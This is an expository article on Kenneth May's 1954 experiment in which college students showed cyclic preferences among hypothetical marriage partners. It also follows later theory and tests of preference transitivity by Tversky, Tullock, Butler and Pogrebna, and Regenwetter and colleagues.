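# Kenneth May's 1954 experiment on cyclic preferences between marriage partners

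## What May tested in 1954, and what the students chose

In 1954, the American mathematician Kenneth O. May published an experiment in which 62 college students chose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. Seventeen of the students preferred partner x to partner y, y to z, and z to x.

Such a pattern is a preference cycle, which May called "circularity". It matters to the study of decisions because the usual theories of choice rule it out by assuming that preferences are transitive. In these theories, someone who prefers x to y ranks x above y, and so picks x when offered only those two. Preferences are transitive when anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Regenwetter and colleagues (2011) write in *Transitivity of preferences* that most major models of decision making share this principle, whether they describe how people choose or prescribe how they should.

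In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) argued from the students' answers that utility theory, the standard way of representing what people want by numbers, cannot reflect individuals' existing preferences in many economic situations, "even to an approximation".

### Why a cycle rules out a utility function

A utility function assigns a number to every option so that the preferred option always gets the higher number. If a person ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 work, and so do 100, 7 and 0.5. The definition in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Utility theory* also covers indifference. The number for x is at least as high as the number for y exactly when the person likes x at least as much as y, so two options the person likes equally get the same number.

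Now suppose that someone prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. A utility function u for this person would have to satisfy

u(x) > u(y) > u(z) > u(x),

and the two ends of the chain require u(x) to be greater than itself. Trying it with actual numbers makes the trouble plain. Give x the number 3 and y the number 2. The preference for y over z forces z below 2, while the preference for z over x forces z above 3. Any two of the three preferences are easy to fit, and the third then always fails.

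None of this depends on how much the person prefers one thing to another. This matters because by 1954 economists had held two different views of what utility numbers mean. *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* (Moscati 2004) gives the history of both. In the 1870s, William Stanley Jevons treated utility as cardinal, meaning a quantity, so that it made sense to ask how much utility one more unit of a good would add. After 1900, Vilfredo Pareto tried to build economics from consumers' choices alone, which led to the ordinal view, on which the numbers represent only an order of preference. A critic of cardinal utility could adopt the ordinal view and give up very little, but a preference cycle is a problem for that view too, because it leaves no order for the numbers to represent.

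It also leaves the person without a best option. Whichever of x, y and z they choose, they prefer one of the others, so they cannot follow the instruction to choose the option with the highest utility.

May saw that the algebra offered a way to test utility theory. A utility function is hard to observe directly, but anyone can ask a person three questions and check the answers for a cycle. May wrote in the 1954 paper, as quoted by Moscati, "Where transitivity does not hold, the use of utility is not justified." A settled cycle shows that no utility function fits the person's preferences, but three transitive answers show only that one could fit those three options, because the same person might still cycle over others.

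### The Condorcet cycle

May's idea of where to look for cycles came from the theory of voting. Suppose three voters, Ann, Ben and Carla, are choosing among x, y and z. From best to worst, Ann ranks them x, y, z, Ben ranks them y, z, x, and Carla ranks them z, x, y. Each voter's ranking is transitive. In a vote between x and y, x wins two to one, because Ann and Carla rank it higher. Between y and z, y wins with the votes of Ann and Ben. If the majority's preferences were transitive, x would also beat z, but it loses because Ben and Carla rank z above x.

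This is a Condorcet cycle, in which a group's majority preferences form a cycle although every member's own ranking is transitive. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician who described it in the eighteenth century, and was familiar to mathematical economists by the early 1950s. McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, called it "well known" that majority voting can have this effect. He then proved that simple majority voting can produce any pattern of group preferences, given suitable voters, and the three-way cycle is only the smallest intransitive one.

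May proposed that the Condorcet cycle might also occur in one person's preferences. If someone compares options in several respects, and each respect gives a different ranking, as Ann, Ben and Carla do, that person's preferences might form the same cycle. This would be harder to accept calmly than a cycle in a group, which has no mind in which the three preferences could conflict.

### From majority rule to the Chicago meeting

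May took a doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley in 1946, with work in mathematical economics. He then spent a year as a consultant to the Cowles Commission, a centre of mathematical economics in Chicago, and taught at Carleton College, a small college in Northfield, Minnesota. In 1952 he published what is now called May's theorem. He proved that, for votes between two options, simple majority voting is the only method that always gives a result (possibly a tie), treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and breaks a tie in an option's favour if a single voter shifts towards it. The theorem is a strong argument for majority rule between any two options. But when a group applies the same rule to three or more options, one pair at a time, the results can form a Condorcet cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

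In the same year May became one of the first reviewers of *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the book in which the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Moscati places the book at the end of a shift among economists, beginning with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), toward treating preference as a formal relation whose properties could be written as axioms. Transitivity was one of the key axioms. Once it was stated as a separate assumption, researchers could ask whether people's preferences were in fact transitive.

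May presented his experiment on marriage partners in Chicago, at the Econometric Society's meeting of December 27 to 29, 1952. In the same session, "Individual Preference Functions", Andreas Papandreou, later prime minister of Greece, reported a rival experiment that found no evidence against transitivity. According to Moscati, these were the first two experimental studies of the condition. The Society, an international association for mathematical and statistical economics, was meeting as part of a joint convention of social science associations. Historians of economics chiefly remember the meeting for a paper by Arrow and Gerard Debreu on the existence of equilibrium in a competitive economy, which the printed programme, the American Economic Association's *ASSA 1952* (1952), lists for the first afternoon.

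The three discussants were well chosen. Two years earlier, Hendrik Houthakker had added to the theory of consumer demand an axiom that rules out cyclical choices. Ward Edwards was an experimental psychologist interested in decisions. Milton Friedman had written one of the few serious critiques of experiments on preference. No abstract of his comments survives, and he told Moscati in 2004 that he did not remember what he had thought. May's abstract appeared in the Society's journal *Econometrica* in July 1953 and already contained the claim that "rational individuals do exhibit patterns that contain circularities". The full paper was the first article in the January 1954 issue.

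### The three partners

May's experiment was informal by later standards. He asked 62 college students, presumably at Carleton, though he gave neither the place nor the date, to choose among three hypothetical marriage partners, x, y and z. He described each partner's intelligence, looks and wealth, and the partners ranked in a different order on each criterion.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Last |
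|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | x | y | z |
| Looks | y | z | x |
| Wealth | z | x | y |

These are the same rankings as those of Ann, Ben and Carla, with criteria instead of voters. Each partner comes first on one criterion, second on another and last on the third, so no partner is better than another in all respects, and counting first places gives a tie. A student who cared only about intelligence would rank the partners x, y, z, one who cared only about looks would rank them y, z, x, and one who cared only about money would rank them z, x, y. The descriptions did not settle how students who cared about all three would choose, and May expected cycles in those students' preferences.

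May showed the students only pairs of partners, and showed the pairs at different times. A student who compares x with y, y with z, and z with x in one sitting may notice that the third answer would conflict with the first two and change it to be consistent. Spreading the questions out makes this less likely. It also gives the student time to forget, or to come to the third pair in a different mood.

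The test was also a forced choice, so the students had to name one partner in each pair and could not say they were indifferent. This makes the results easy to read, because every student gave three clear answers. But a student who liked two partners equally well still had to pick one, and readers cannot tell such a pick from a real preference.

The choices were also imaginary, as they had been in earlier work of this sort. In 1930 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone asked a research assistant to choose among more than 200 combinations of hats, shoes and overcoats, to draw her indifference curves, the lines that join combinations a person likes equally. In a 1951 study, Stephen Rousseas and Albert Hart tried something similar with a class of students at Columbia University, using plates of bacon and scrambled eggs. May thanked Rousseas for comments on the marriage paper. Friedman and W.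 Allen Wallis had objected to Thurstone's study in 1942 that a satisfactory experiment needs "actual reactions to actual stimuli". The objection also applies to May's experiment, since the students were not going to marry any of the partners described. But people plainly weigh several unlike things when choosing whom to marry, and most of May's students had probably thought more about that choice than about trading hats for overcoats.

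### The answers

Three questions with two possible answers each allow eight patterns of answers. Six of them correspond to a ranking of the three partners. The other two are cycles: x over y, y over z and z over x, or the reverse of all three preferences. Seventeen of the 62 students, or 27 percent, gave a cyclic pattern, and by Moscati's account all 17 chose the first cycle.

The share alone would be weak evidence. Two of the eight possible patterns are cycles, so if every student had answered every question by tossing a coin, there would have been about 15 or 16 cycles, close to the number May found. But all 17 cycles ran the same way, and the chance of that with coin tossing is about one in 65,000. The answers were therefore not pure guesswork. This doesn't show that 17 people had settled cyclic preferences, because a student whose answers waver around an ordinary ranking can also fall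 into one cycle much more often than into its reverse. May thought the students had chosen, in each pair, the partner who was better on two of the three criteria, which produces exactly the cycle that occurred.

The remaining 45 students gave answers that fit some utility function, even though May had arranged the descriptions to bring out cyclic preferences. The experiment casts doubt on the assumption that such preferences never occur, or occur so rarely that theorists can ignore them, but it does not suggest that they are the norm.

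The cyclic preferences of 17 students do not show whether the class also cycled as a group, in Condorcet's sense. A majority of 62 is 32, so each of the three preferences in the cycle needed 15 more votes from the other 45 students. Any ranking of the partners agrees with one or two of those preferences. If the 45 had divided evenly among the six possible rankings, all three preferences would have had clear majorities and the class would have cycled. If all 45 had ranked the partners x, y, z, then x would have beaten z by 45 votes to 17, and the majority would have had a transitive ranking. Moscati does not report vote totals for the separate pairs.

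The answers also don't show how the 17 would have ranked the three partners side by side, because the students were presented only with pairs, "never with all three alternatives at once", as Moscati puts it. A student whose choices formed a cycle could not have ranked all three partners without contradicting at least one of those choices. Some later authors, including the economist Gordon Tullock in 1964, attributed the cycles to the forced choice, which had kept the students from answering that they were indifferent.

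In Chicago, Edwards had pointed out that a theorist can adopt transitivity as an axiom or treat it as an observable property of people's choices. In the second case, according to the published abstract, which Moscati quotes, "there is no reason to suppose that all choices will be transitive". May took the second view and applied it to ordinary economics. Consumers usually choose among bundles of goods, which they may rank in one order by one criterion and in a different order by another, just as the students could with x, y and z. May saw no reason to rule out cycles there either. He concluded that the question worth asking was now "Under what conditions does transitivity fail?" rather than whether preferences are transitive.

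## May's explanation: a majority vote among criteria

May explained the 17 cycles by supposing that those students had counted criteria. Someone who follows the majority-of-criteria rule compares two options and chooses the one that is better on more of the criteria. The students had only brief descriptions to go on, which Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, reprint. Partner x was very intelligent, plain looking and well off. Partner y was intelligent, very good looking and poor. Partner z was fairly intelligent, good looking and rich. Counting criteria gives these choices:

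| Pair | Better on intelligence | Better on looks | Better on wealth | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | x | y | x | x |
| y and z | y | y | z | y |
| z and x | x | z | z | z |

Each criterion ranks the partners transitively. The cycle comes from counting criteria, because a different pair forms the majority in each comparison. x beats y on intelligence and wealth, and y beats z on intelligence and looks. Intelligence is the only criterion in both majorities, so it is the only one on which x must beat z, and one criterion out of three is not a majority.

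A stricter rule than a majority vote can still produce cycles. Bar-Hillel and Margalit imagine someone who compares options on twelve equally important criteria and chooses an option if it is better on at least eleven. This rule can produce a cycle once there are twelve options. The ranking on any one criterion cannot contain a cycle, so on each criterion at least one choice in the cycle must go to the worse option. Each choice can go against only one criterion, so twelve criteria require at least twelve choices, just as May's three criteria require three.

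### Criteria in place of voters

In May's general framework, a person's criteria take the place of voters, and the person's preference takes the place of the group's decision. May wrote in the abstract that the framework "predicts circularities" when people base their preferences on many criteria.

May's *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952) contains the theorem about elections that gives one reason to combine criteria by counting them. The theorem singles out simple majority voting, and its proof is short. Because the method treats all voters alike, only the number of ballots of each kind matters. Suppose that equal numbers of voters prefer x and y. Reversing every ballot leaves those numbers unchanged, so the result must stay the same. But the method also treats both options alike, so reversing every ballot must reverse the result.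 The result must therefore be a tie, since only a tie is its own reverse. Shifting voters towards x one at a time leads from such a tie to any case in which x has more supporters. The first shift breaks the tie in x's favour, and further shifts cannot undo the win. The same reasoning applies to y.

The theorem also applies to one person with several criteria. A person must use the majority-of-criteria rule if they know only which option is better on each criterion, want a definite answer, give all criteria equal standing, have no bias towards either option, and let one more criterion break a tie. In *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, Nurmi finds the rule natural when the criteria matter about equally. Nurmi compares three universities by research, teaching and external impact, which produces the same cycle as May's partners.

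It is doubtful that criteria should have equal standing. They lack the claim to equal treatment that voters have as people, and their number depends on how the chooser divides them up, whereas anyone can count voters. If a student treats face and figure as separate criteria, and both give the same ranking as looks did, x and y tie at two criteria each. This removes the cycle, but the preferences still fit no utility function, because y beats z, z beats x, and x ties with y.

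Nurmi shows that how the comparisons are grouped can even reverse a choice between two options. Suppose someone compares two candidates, X and Y, on three policy issues, using five criteria for each. X is better on two of the three issues by each of three criteria, and Y is better on all three issues by the other two. If the person first finds the winner on each criterion, X wins by three criteria to two. But if X's six advantages are spread evenly, with two on each issue, Y leads by three criteria to two on every issue, so Y wins all three when the person counts by issue first.

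Counting criteria can also produce the cycles May expected among bundles of goods. Suppose three baskets contain bread, cheese and wine in the amounts (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3). A shopper who always chose the basket with more of two of the three goods would prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Few people shop like this, because they also care how much more of each good they get, and prices give them a common measure. Cycles among bundles are therefore possible, but the example gives no reason to think they are common.

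### Arrow's theorem for one person

Someone who wants to avoid cycles might look for a better way of combining the rankings. Arrow's impossibility theorem limits what such a search can find. It applies to any finite number of voters from two upwards and to three or more options. With criteria in place of voters, its conditions are as follows:

- The method always produces a ranking, so the person's preferences are transitive.
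- It works for every possible set of rankings by criterion (unrestricted domain).
- An option that is better than another on every criterion ranks higher overall (the Pareto condition).
- The overall preference between x and y depends only on how x and y compare on each criterion (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- There is no criterion whose order always decides (non-dictatorship).

No method meets all five. The majority-of-criteria rule meets all but the first.

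Several authors have taken this to mean that individuals face the same problems as groups. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe a novice who wants to buy a computer and consults several consumer guides, each with its own ranking. By Arrow's theorem, every way of combining these rankings has some defect, and Bar-Hillel and Margalit suggest that an occasional cycle may be less trouble than the alternatives. Kavka's *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?* (1991) questioned the common assumption that the theory of rational choice is much better founded for individuals than for groups. In 2011 the philosopher Samir Okasha applied Arrow's theorem to scientists choosing between theories, treating Thomas Kuhn's five criteria for a good theory as the voters.

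But some of the conditions, most clearly non-dictatorship, are much less compelling for one person than for a society. A citizen has reason to complain if another citizen's preferences always prevail, but a person does no injustice to wealth or looks by always letting intelligence decide. By Bar-Hillel and Margalit's account, 21 of the 45 students with transitive preferences in May's experiment ranked the partners from most to least intelligent, as a "dictatorship" of intelligence would. A person who really chose this way, however, would have to accept any loss of looks and wealth for the slightest gain in intelligence.

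Independence is also open to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* finds surprisingly little argument for it in the literature. One argument is that methods which violate it let voters gain by misreporting their preferences, for instance by ranking a strong rival last. This argument doesn't apply when the voters are criteria, because criteria can't misreport preferences.

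A person who gives up independence could use the Borda count, which awards points by rank on each criterion. If first place earns two points, second place one and last place none, May's three partners tie with three points each. If only x and y are available, the better partner on each criterion gets one point, and x wins by two points to one. The Borda count therefore avoids the cycle but introduces menu dependence, meaning that the preference between x and y depends on whether z is available.

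The demand for an unrestricted domain may also be excessive, since a person doesn't face every possible conflict of criteria. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting by an odd number of voters always gives a ranking if the options can be placed along a line so that each voter likes them less and less moving away from a favourite in either direction. A choice between a small, a medium and a large house could fit this pattern, with the small one best on cost, the medium one on convenience and the large one on space. May's three partners cannot fit it, because the middle option on the line would never come last, and each partner comes last on some criterion.

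### Adding up scores

Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, which leave out how much better one option is than another. Someone who has that information can score each partner on each criterion, multiply the scores by weights and add them up. The result is always transitive, because each partner gets a single number. Here are some invented scores out of ten that agree with May's rankings:

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth | Total |
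|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 9 | 2 | 6 | 17 |
| y | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| z | 5 | 7 | 9 | 21 |

With equal weights, the order is z, y, x. Although y is worse than x on two of the three criteria, y now ranks higher because of a large lead in looks. If intelligence counts three times as much as each of the other criteria, the totals become 35, 32 and 31, and the order is x, y, z.

The drawback is that the person must be able to compare strengths of preference. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, explains how this might work for money. An experimenter asks someone to name an amount between $0 and $100 such that going from $0 to that amount matters as much to them as going from that amount to $100. If the answer is $40, then $40 gets a score halfway between the scores of $0 and $100. Finding further midpoints in the same way fills in the scale.

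This method does not fix the unit of the scale, because multiplying all the scores by three preserves every midpoint. For a single criterion the unit makes no difference, but tripling the intelligence scores alone moved x from last place to first. The person therefore also has to judge how much intelligence is worth a given amount of looks or wealth, which cannot be worked out from the rankings. A student who could not make that judgement had some reason to count criteria instead.

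### The additive difference model

Counting criteria and adding scores are two ends of a wider range. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described that range with the additive difference model. A person following it compares two options on one criterion at a time, gives each difference a value, and adds the values. x is chosen over y when

f₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + … + fₙ(uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)) > 0,

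where uᵢ(x) is the score of x on criterion i, and fᵢ turns a difference in scores into an advantage or disadvantage. Tversky requires each fᵢ to be continuous and increasing, with fᵢ(−d) = −fᵢ(d), so that an advantage for x is an equally large disadvantage for y.

If every f is linear, so that fᵢ(d) = tᵢd for some positive weight tᵢ, the sum splits into two parts, one for each option. x is then chosen exactly when

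t₁u₁(x) + … + tₙuₙ(x) > t₁u₁(y) + … + tₙuₙ(y).

Each side depends on only one option, so it is a utility function, and preferences are transitive. If f instead gives +1 for any advantage and −1 for any disadvantage, the sum is the number of criteria favouring x minus the number favouring y, which is May's rule. The invented scores illustrate both cases and one in between, where f takes the square root of the size of each difference and keeps its sign.

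| Comparison | Differences in intelligence, looks, wealth | Sum, linear f | Sum, square-root f | Sum, sign only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x minus y | +2, −7, +4 | −1 | +0.77 | +1 |
| y minus z | +2, +2, −7 | −3 | +0.18 | +1 |
| z minus x | −4, +5, +3 | +4 | +1.97 | +1 |

The linear column again gives the order z, y, x, while the other two columns give May's cycle. The sign-only f jumps at zero and is flat elsewhere, so it is only a limiting case of Tversky's model, but the square-root f meets all the model's requirements. A person who uses the square-root f still cycles, even though they consider every score and give larger differences more weight, if less than proportionally. May's students could therefore have cycled without counting criteria.

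Tversky proved more generally that with three or more criteria, the model guarantees transitivity only if every f is linear. With two criteria, f₁ and f₂ must be the same function apart from a change of unit. With one criterion, preferences are always transitive. Whenever the condition fails, some possible set of options produces a cycle, though not every set does.

Tversky also gave reasons why people might compare options this way. It is easier to judge which of two job candidates is more intelligent, and by how much, than to judge the combined worth of one candidate's intelligence and emotional stability. How the options are presented may also matter. Tversky expected voters to evaluate political candidates separately when each sets out a full programme in turn. Voters are more likely to compare candidates issue by issue and add up the differences if the candidates debate one issue after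 another.

### Lotteries that are more likely to pay more

The same mechanism can produce cycles among lotteries. In 1959 Hugo Steinhaus and S. Trybula showed that, of three independent lotteries, A can be more likely than not to pay more than B, B more likely than not to pay more than C, and C more likely than not to pay more than A. This is the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox. David Butler and Pavlo Blavatskyy turned it into a voting paradox with a single voter, in an example that Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, retell. A broker will receive a reward for picking the portfolio that earns more, and so cares only about which one is likelier to come out ahead. Each portfolio has three equally likely returns, in millions of dollars:

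- A returns 4, 4 or 1.
- B returns 3 in every case.
- C returns 5, 2 or 2.

A beats B whenever it returns 4, which has probability 2/3. B beats C whenever C returns 2, also with probability 2/3. C beats A if C returns 5, or if C returns 2 and A returns 1, and the probability of this is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. The broker should therefore choose A over B, B over C and C over A. All three have an average return of 3 million, so someone who cared only about the average would be indifferent.

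The criteria here are the 27 equally likely combinations of returns, each of which ranks the portfolios by what they earn. A earns more than B in 18 combinations, B earns more than C in 18, and C earns more than A in 15. As in May's rule, the size of the difference doesn't matter.

Butler and Pogrebna used the paradox to design lotteries that might produce cycles in people with no special reason to back the likelier winner. They gave 100 undergraduates at the University of Warwick eleven sets of three lotteries, each lottery with three equally likely prizes in pounds. One set was a control of a type familiar from earlier research. The students chose between the lotteries in each pair, and later answered all 33 questions again in a new order. They also ranked the three lotteries in each set side by side, which May's students never did. As in May's experiment, they could not answer that they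 were indifferent, but here each student played one chosen lottery for cash.

Averaged over the ten main sets, 26.5 percent of the answer patterns were cycles, compared with 6 percent in the control. The rate ranged from 18 to 59 percent. The highest rate came from a set in which X paid £15, £15 or £3, Y paid £10 for certain, and Z paid £27, £5 or £5. Butler and Pogrebna expected many cycles there because 19 of 27 people had cycled over it in a pilot. In a similar set, they made X's minimum prize higher than Z's, which removes the Steinhaus-Trybula cycle, and raised Z's top prize to compensate. The rate fell to 21 percent.

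Students who wavered between transitive rankings could have produced some of these cycles. Suppose a student answers each question using a ranking picked at random, with equal probability, from three: X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. Each answer then has a two-in-three chance of agreeing with the cycle X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X, so the whole cycle has a probability of 8/27 and its reverse 1/27. The total is one third, which is the highest rate of cycles that independent draws from transitive rankings can produce and is well below 59 percent.

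The side-by-side rankings are also evidence against wavering. In the set with the most cycles, students chose Y over Z only 35.5 percent of the time but ranked Y first among all three 48.5 percent of the time. Any ranking with Y first also has Y above Z, so wavering between fixed rankings cannot explain the difference. The students' preferences seem to have depended on which options were presented together.

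However, most of the cycles ran in the opposite direction to the one that counting predicts. They made up about 19 of the 26 percentage points, and the other 7 were cycles in which the student always chose the likelier winner. In the set with the most cycles, the likelier winner is X against Y, Y against Z, and Z against X, but majorities of 71.5, 64.5 and 73 percent chose the other lottery in each pair. Butler and Pogrebna suggest that students comparing Z with a guaranteed £10 looked mainly at the £27 prize, and paid more attention to the probabilities once X was also on offer. The experiment therefore supports May's broader idea that comparing options in several respects can produce cycles, but most of its cycles cannot have come from a majority count.

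## Were the cycles real? Replies and new tests since 1957

May asked each student each question only once, so he could not tell a settled preference from a slip or a passing mood. Papandreou, who had presented the rival experiment in Chicago, repeated his own questions in a study published in 1957. Eighteen students chose between bundles of four tickets, for instance three basketball games and one symphony concert, two of each, or one game and three concerts. Ten activities made 45 pairs, and comparing the three bundles for each pair two at a time gave 135 questions. The students answered all of them at each of six sittings over two and a half weeks.

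This let Papandreou test a condition on P(xy), the probability that a person chooses x over y. If P(xy) and P(yz) are both at least one half, the condition requires P(xz) to be at least as large as P(yz). With 18 students and 45 sets, he had 810 cases. Moscati reports that at least 704 of them, or 87 percent, were consistent with the condition. Papandreou called the evidence "overwhelming by any criterion", although he did not know the statistical properties of his test.

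However, the bundles could hardly test May's explanation, the majority-of-criteria rule. There were only two kinds of ticket, and one bundle always had more games while the other had more concerts, so each bundle was better on one criterion and the rule produced a tie.

In the same year the sociologist Arnold Rose reported that 74 students at the University of Minnesota had compared every pair of crimes from a list of 13 and chosen the more serious one. They could not call two crimes equally serious, and they repeated the task two months later. Rose counted 341 cycles in the first run and 336 in the second. More than 90 percent of the first run's cycles did not recur, and he blamed these on carelessness. The others involved crimes that the student had ranked close together beforehand. Rose thought the student was indifferent between them and had picked at random.

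Thirteen crimes form 286 sets of three, which makes 21,164 sets for 74 students. If each of Rose's cycles involved three crimes, only about 1.6 percent of the sets produced one. If the second run's cycles had been spread evenly over all the sets, about 5 of the original 341 would have recurred, but as many as 34 could have, given Rose's figures. Any excess could come from near-ties, which make cycles likely in the same sets each time, or from a few stable cycles. Rose also asked about only one criterion, seriousness, whereas May's students had to weigh three.

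### Tullock's objection and menu dependence

Gordon Tullock replied in 1964 without using new data. He argued that a student who can rank all three partners has transitive preferences, so if that student's choices between pairs form a cycle, the student must have changed their mind between choices. This was possible because May had shown the pairs at different times.

The argument assumes that a student's preference between two partners stays the same when a third is on offer. Tullock conceded that it might change, which would be menu dependence. Suppose a student compares two partners by counting the criteria on which each is better, and so prefers z to x. Among all three partners, each is best on one criterion, so counting no longer helps, and the student ranks them by intelligence as x, y, z. The next day the student might well choose z over x from the pair and rank x above z among the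 three again, without having changed their mind.

May could have separated the two explanations by asking for the pair choices, then a ranking of all three partners, then the pair choices again. Students with menu-dependent preferences would repeat the cycle, and would give the same ranking if asked again, while students who had changed their minds would have no tendency to repeat the cycle. Butler and Pogrebna's results favour menu dependence, at least for lotteries.

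Menu dependence is also a weaker defense of utility theory than Tullock's argument requires. A student whose preferences depend on the menu can still rank the partners in each menu, but a utility function gives each partner a single number, so z cannot have a higher number than x in the pair and a lower one among the three. May was therefore still right that no utility function fits the 17 students' choices if menu dependence produced their cycles, but wrong if the students slipped or changed their minds.

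### Could slips have produced 17 cycles?

All 17 cycles ran in the same direction, so occasional mistakes by people with ordinary rankings are a more plausible alternative to May's explanation than pure guessing. May did not calculate how many cycles such mistakes could produce, but his totals allow a rough estimate.

Suppose every student has a ranking and answers each question against it with the same probability e. A student who ranks the partners x, y, z produces May's cycle by correctly choosing x over y and y over z, but mistakenly choosing z over x. This has probability (1 − e)²e, which peaks at 4/27 when e is one third. No other ranking makes the cycle more likely than that, as long as students answer correctly at least half the time. Sixty-two students would therefore produce on average at most about 9 cycles in May's direction, and the chance of 17 or more is under 1 percent. At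 an error rate of one third, they would also produce about 5 cycles in the reverse direction, but there were none.

Slips may be more common on some pairs than on others. If all 62 students ranked the partners x, y, z and slipped only when comparing x and z, 27 percent of the time, there would be 17 cycles, all in May's direction. But then the other 45 students would all have answered in the order x, y, z, and only 21 did. If only these 21 and the 17 with cycles held that ranking, the slip rate on x and z would be 17 out of 38, or 45 percent. That is close to chance, on the pair that should have been easiest for them because x is at the top of their ranking and z at the bottom.

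A second round of questions would have helped a good deal in telling whether the cycles were real. If students chose against their preference a third of the time on every pair, only two or three of the 17 would have repeated the cycle. If they chose almost at random between x and z alone, about 8 would have repeated it. If they had settled cyclic preferences, nearly all would have. After a dozen rounds, May could have seen whether each student usually chose z over x or did so only about half the time.

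### Tversky's repeated choices

Tversky ran an experiment of this kind with gambles in 1969. He tested weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if someone chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, they also choose x over z at least half the time. Anyone who meets Papandreou's condition also meets this one. Tversky remarked that seven earlier experiments, including May's and Papandreou's, had found no significant violation of it. This is a weak objection to May's experiment, because his students answered each question only once, so there are no frequencies to test.

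The five gambles ran from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, in steps of 1/24 and 25 cents. Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the probability only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in probability were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore these small differences and choose the higher prize between neighbouring gambles, but to choose the better chance between gambles that were far apart. He called this rule a lexicographic semiorder, in which people choose by one criterion if the options differ enough on it, and otherwise by another.

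Tversky gave 18 Harvard undergraduates a preliminary test and invited back the eight whose answers showed the pattern. Over five weekly sessions, they chose between the gambles in each pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so that they would not remember their answers. If the gambles are labeled a to e, from the highest prize to the lowest, the first subject chose a over b 75 percent of the time, b over c 85 percent, c over d 80 percent and d over e 85 percent, yet chose e over a 85 percent of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the expected direction, and five of the violations were statistically significant by Tversky's test. One of the six described the rule almost exactly in an interview, but when asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

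Tversky's second experiment was closer to May's. Thirty-six undergraduates chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Fifteen of them tended to ignore small differences in ability, and Tversky built new sets of applicants around the size of difference that each ignored. About 31 percent of the sets of three applicants then produced a cycle, compared with the 20 percent he would have expected under weak stochastic transitivity. A majority count could not have produced these cycles. In every pair, the applicant with less ability was better on both other criteria, so counting would have put all the applicants in one order.

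Neither experiment shows how common such cycles are, because Tversky selected his subjects. He wanted to find out whether reliable cycles could occur at all.

### Wavering between rankings

In *Transitivity of preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober object that Tversky's frequencies can look cyclic even if the person has a transitive ranking at every moment. They imagine an adviser who meets a student three times a week and always picks the nearer of any two places. On Mondays she teaches beside the alumni centre, on Wednesdays beside the library, and on Fridays across the street from the coffee shop. Her three rankings by distance match those of Ann, Ben and Carla. Over many weeks, her choices therefore form the same cycle, with each preference holding two thirds of the time, which violates weak stochastic transitivity.

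Their alternative is a mixture model. Each time a person chooses, one of the possible rankings is in force, and P(xy) is the total probability of the rankings that place x above y. The rankings may have any probabilities, but the model still rules something out:

P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) ≤ 1.

We can see why by giving each ranking 1 point if x is above y, adding 1 if y is above z, and subtracting 1 if x is above z. If the first two conditions hold, so does the third, and the total is 1. Otherwise, at most one of the first two holds, so the total is at most 1. The average over any mixture of rankings therefore cannot exceed 1. The adviser's figures give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, which is exactly 1. Someone who chose x over y 90 percent of the time, y over z 90 percent and x over z 70 percent would satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but the sum would be 1.1, which no mixture of rankings could produce.

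Wavering accounts for the number of cycles May found better than slips do. If each of the 62 students had wavered evenly among the adviser's three rankings, picking one at random for each question, about 18 would have given May's cycle and about 2 its reverse. But only about 9 would have answered in the order x, y, z, whereas 21 did. To explain that difference, some students would have had to favour intelligence more firmly than others.

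Regenwetter and colleagues also object to counting cycles, and name May's study as one that does this. Suppose someone choosing among the numbers from 0 to 101 always prefers the larger of two numbers, with one exception. If they prefer 0 to 2, they have one cycle of three numbers. If they instead prefer 0 to 101, they have a hundred such cycles, although in both cases reversing one preference would restore the ranking. The number of cycles is therefore a poor measure of how far someone is from being transitive. The problem doesn't arise in this form in May's experiment, because each student compared only three partners and could have at most one cycle.

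They then tested the mixture model on 107 sets of results that pooled the answers of many people, May's among them. Twelve sets fell outside the model's limits, four of them significantly, which is no more than chance would produce. But pooling can hide cyclic preferences. If half a class had May's cycle as a settled preference and the other half ranked the partners z, y, x, the pooled figures would be P(xy) = 1/2, P(yz) = 1/2 and P(xz) = 0. The sum would be 1, which is within the model's limits.

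Results for individuals are better evidence. Six of Tversky's eight subjects fell outside the limits, but only one did so significantly. Regenwetter and colleagues repeated his experiment with 18 unselected students, using his gambles at 2007 prices, a second set with equal average winnings, and a third with prizes such as film rentals and coffee. Each student compared every pair 20 times. Two of the 54 resulting data sets violated the model significantly, both from the same student. In simulations the test detected about 77 percent of a wide range of alternatives, so it would probably have found cycles if they had been common and stable.

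Statisticians have also disagreed about Tversky's own analysis. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne corrected his significance test and found only one significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. In 2005 Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson compared several models using Bayesian methods and sided with Tversky, but did not include the mixture model.

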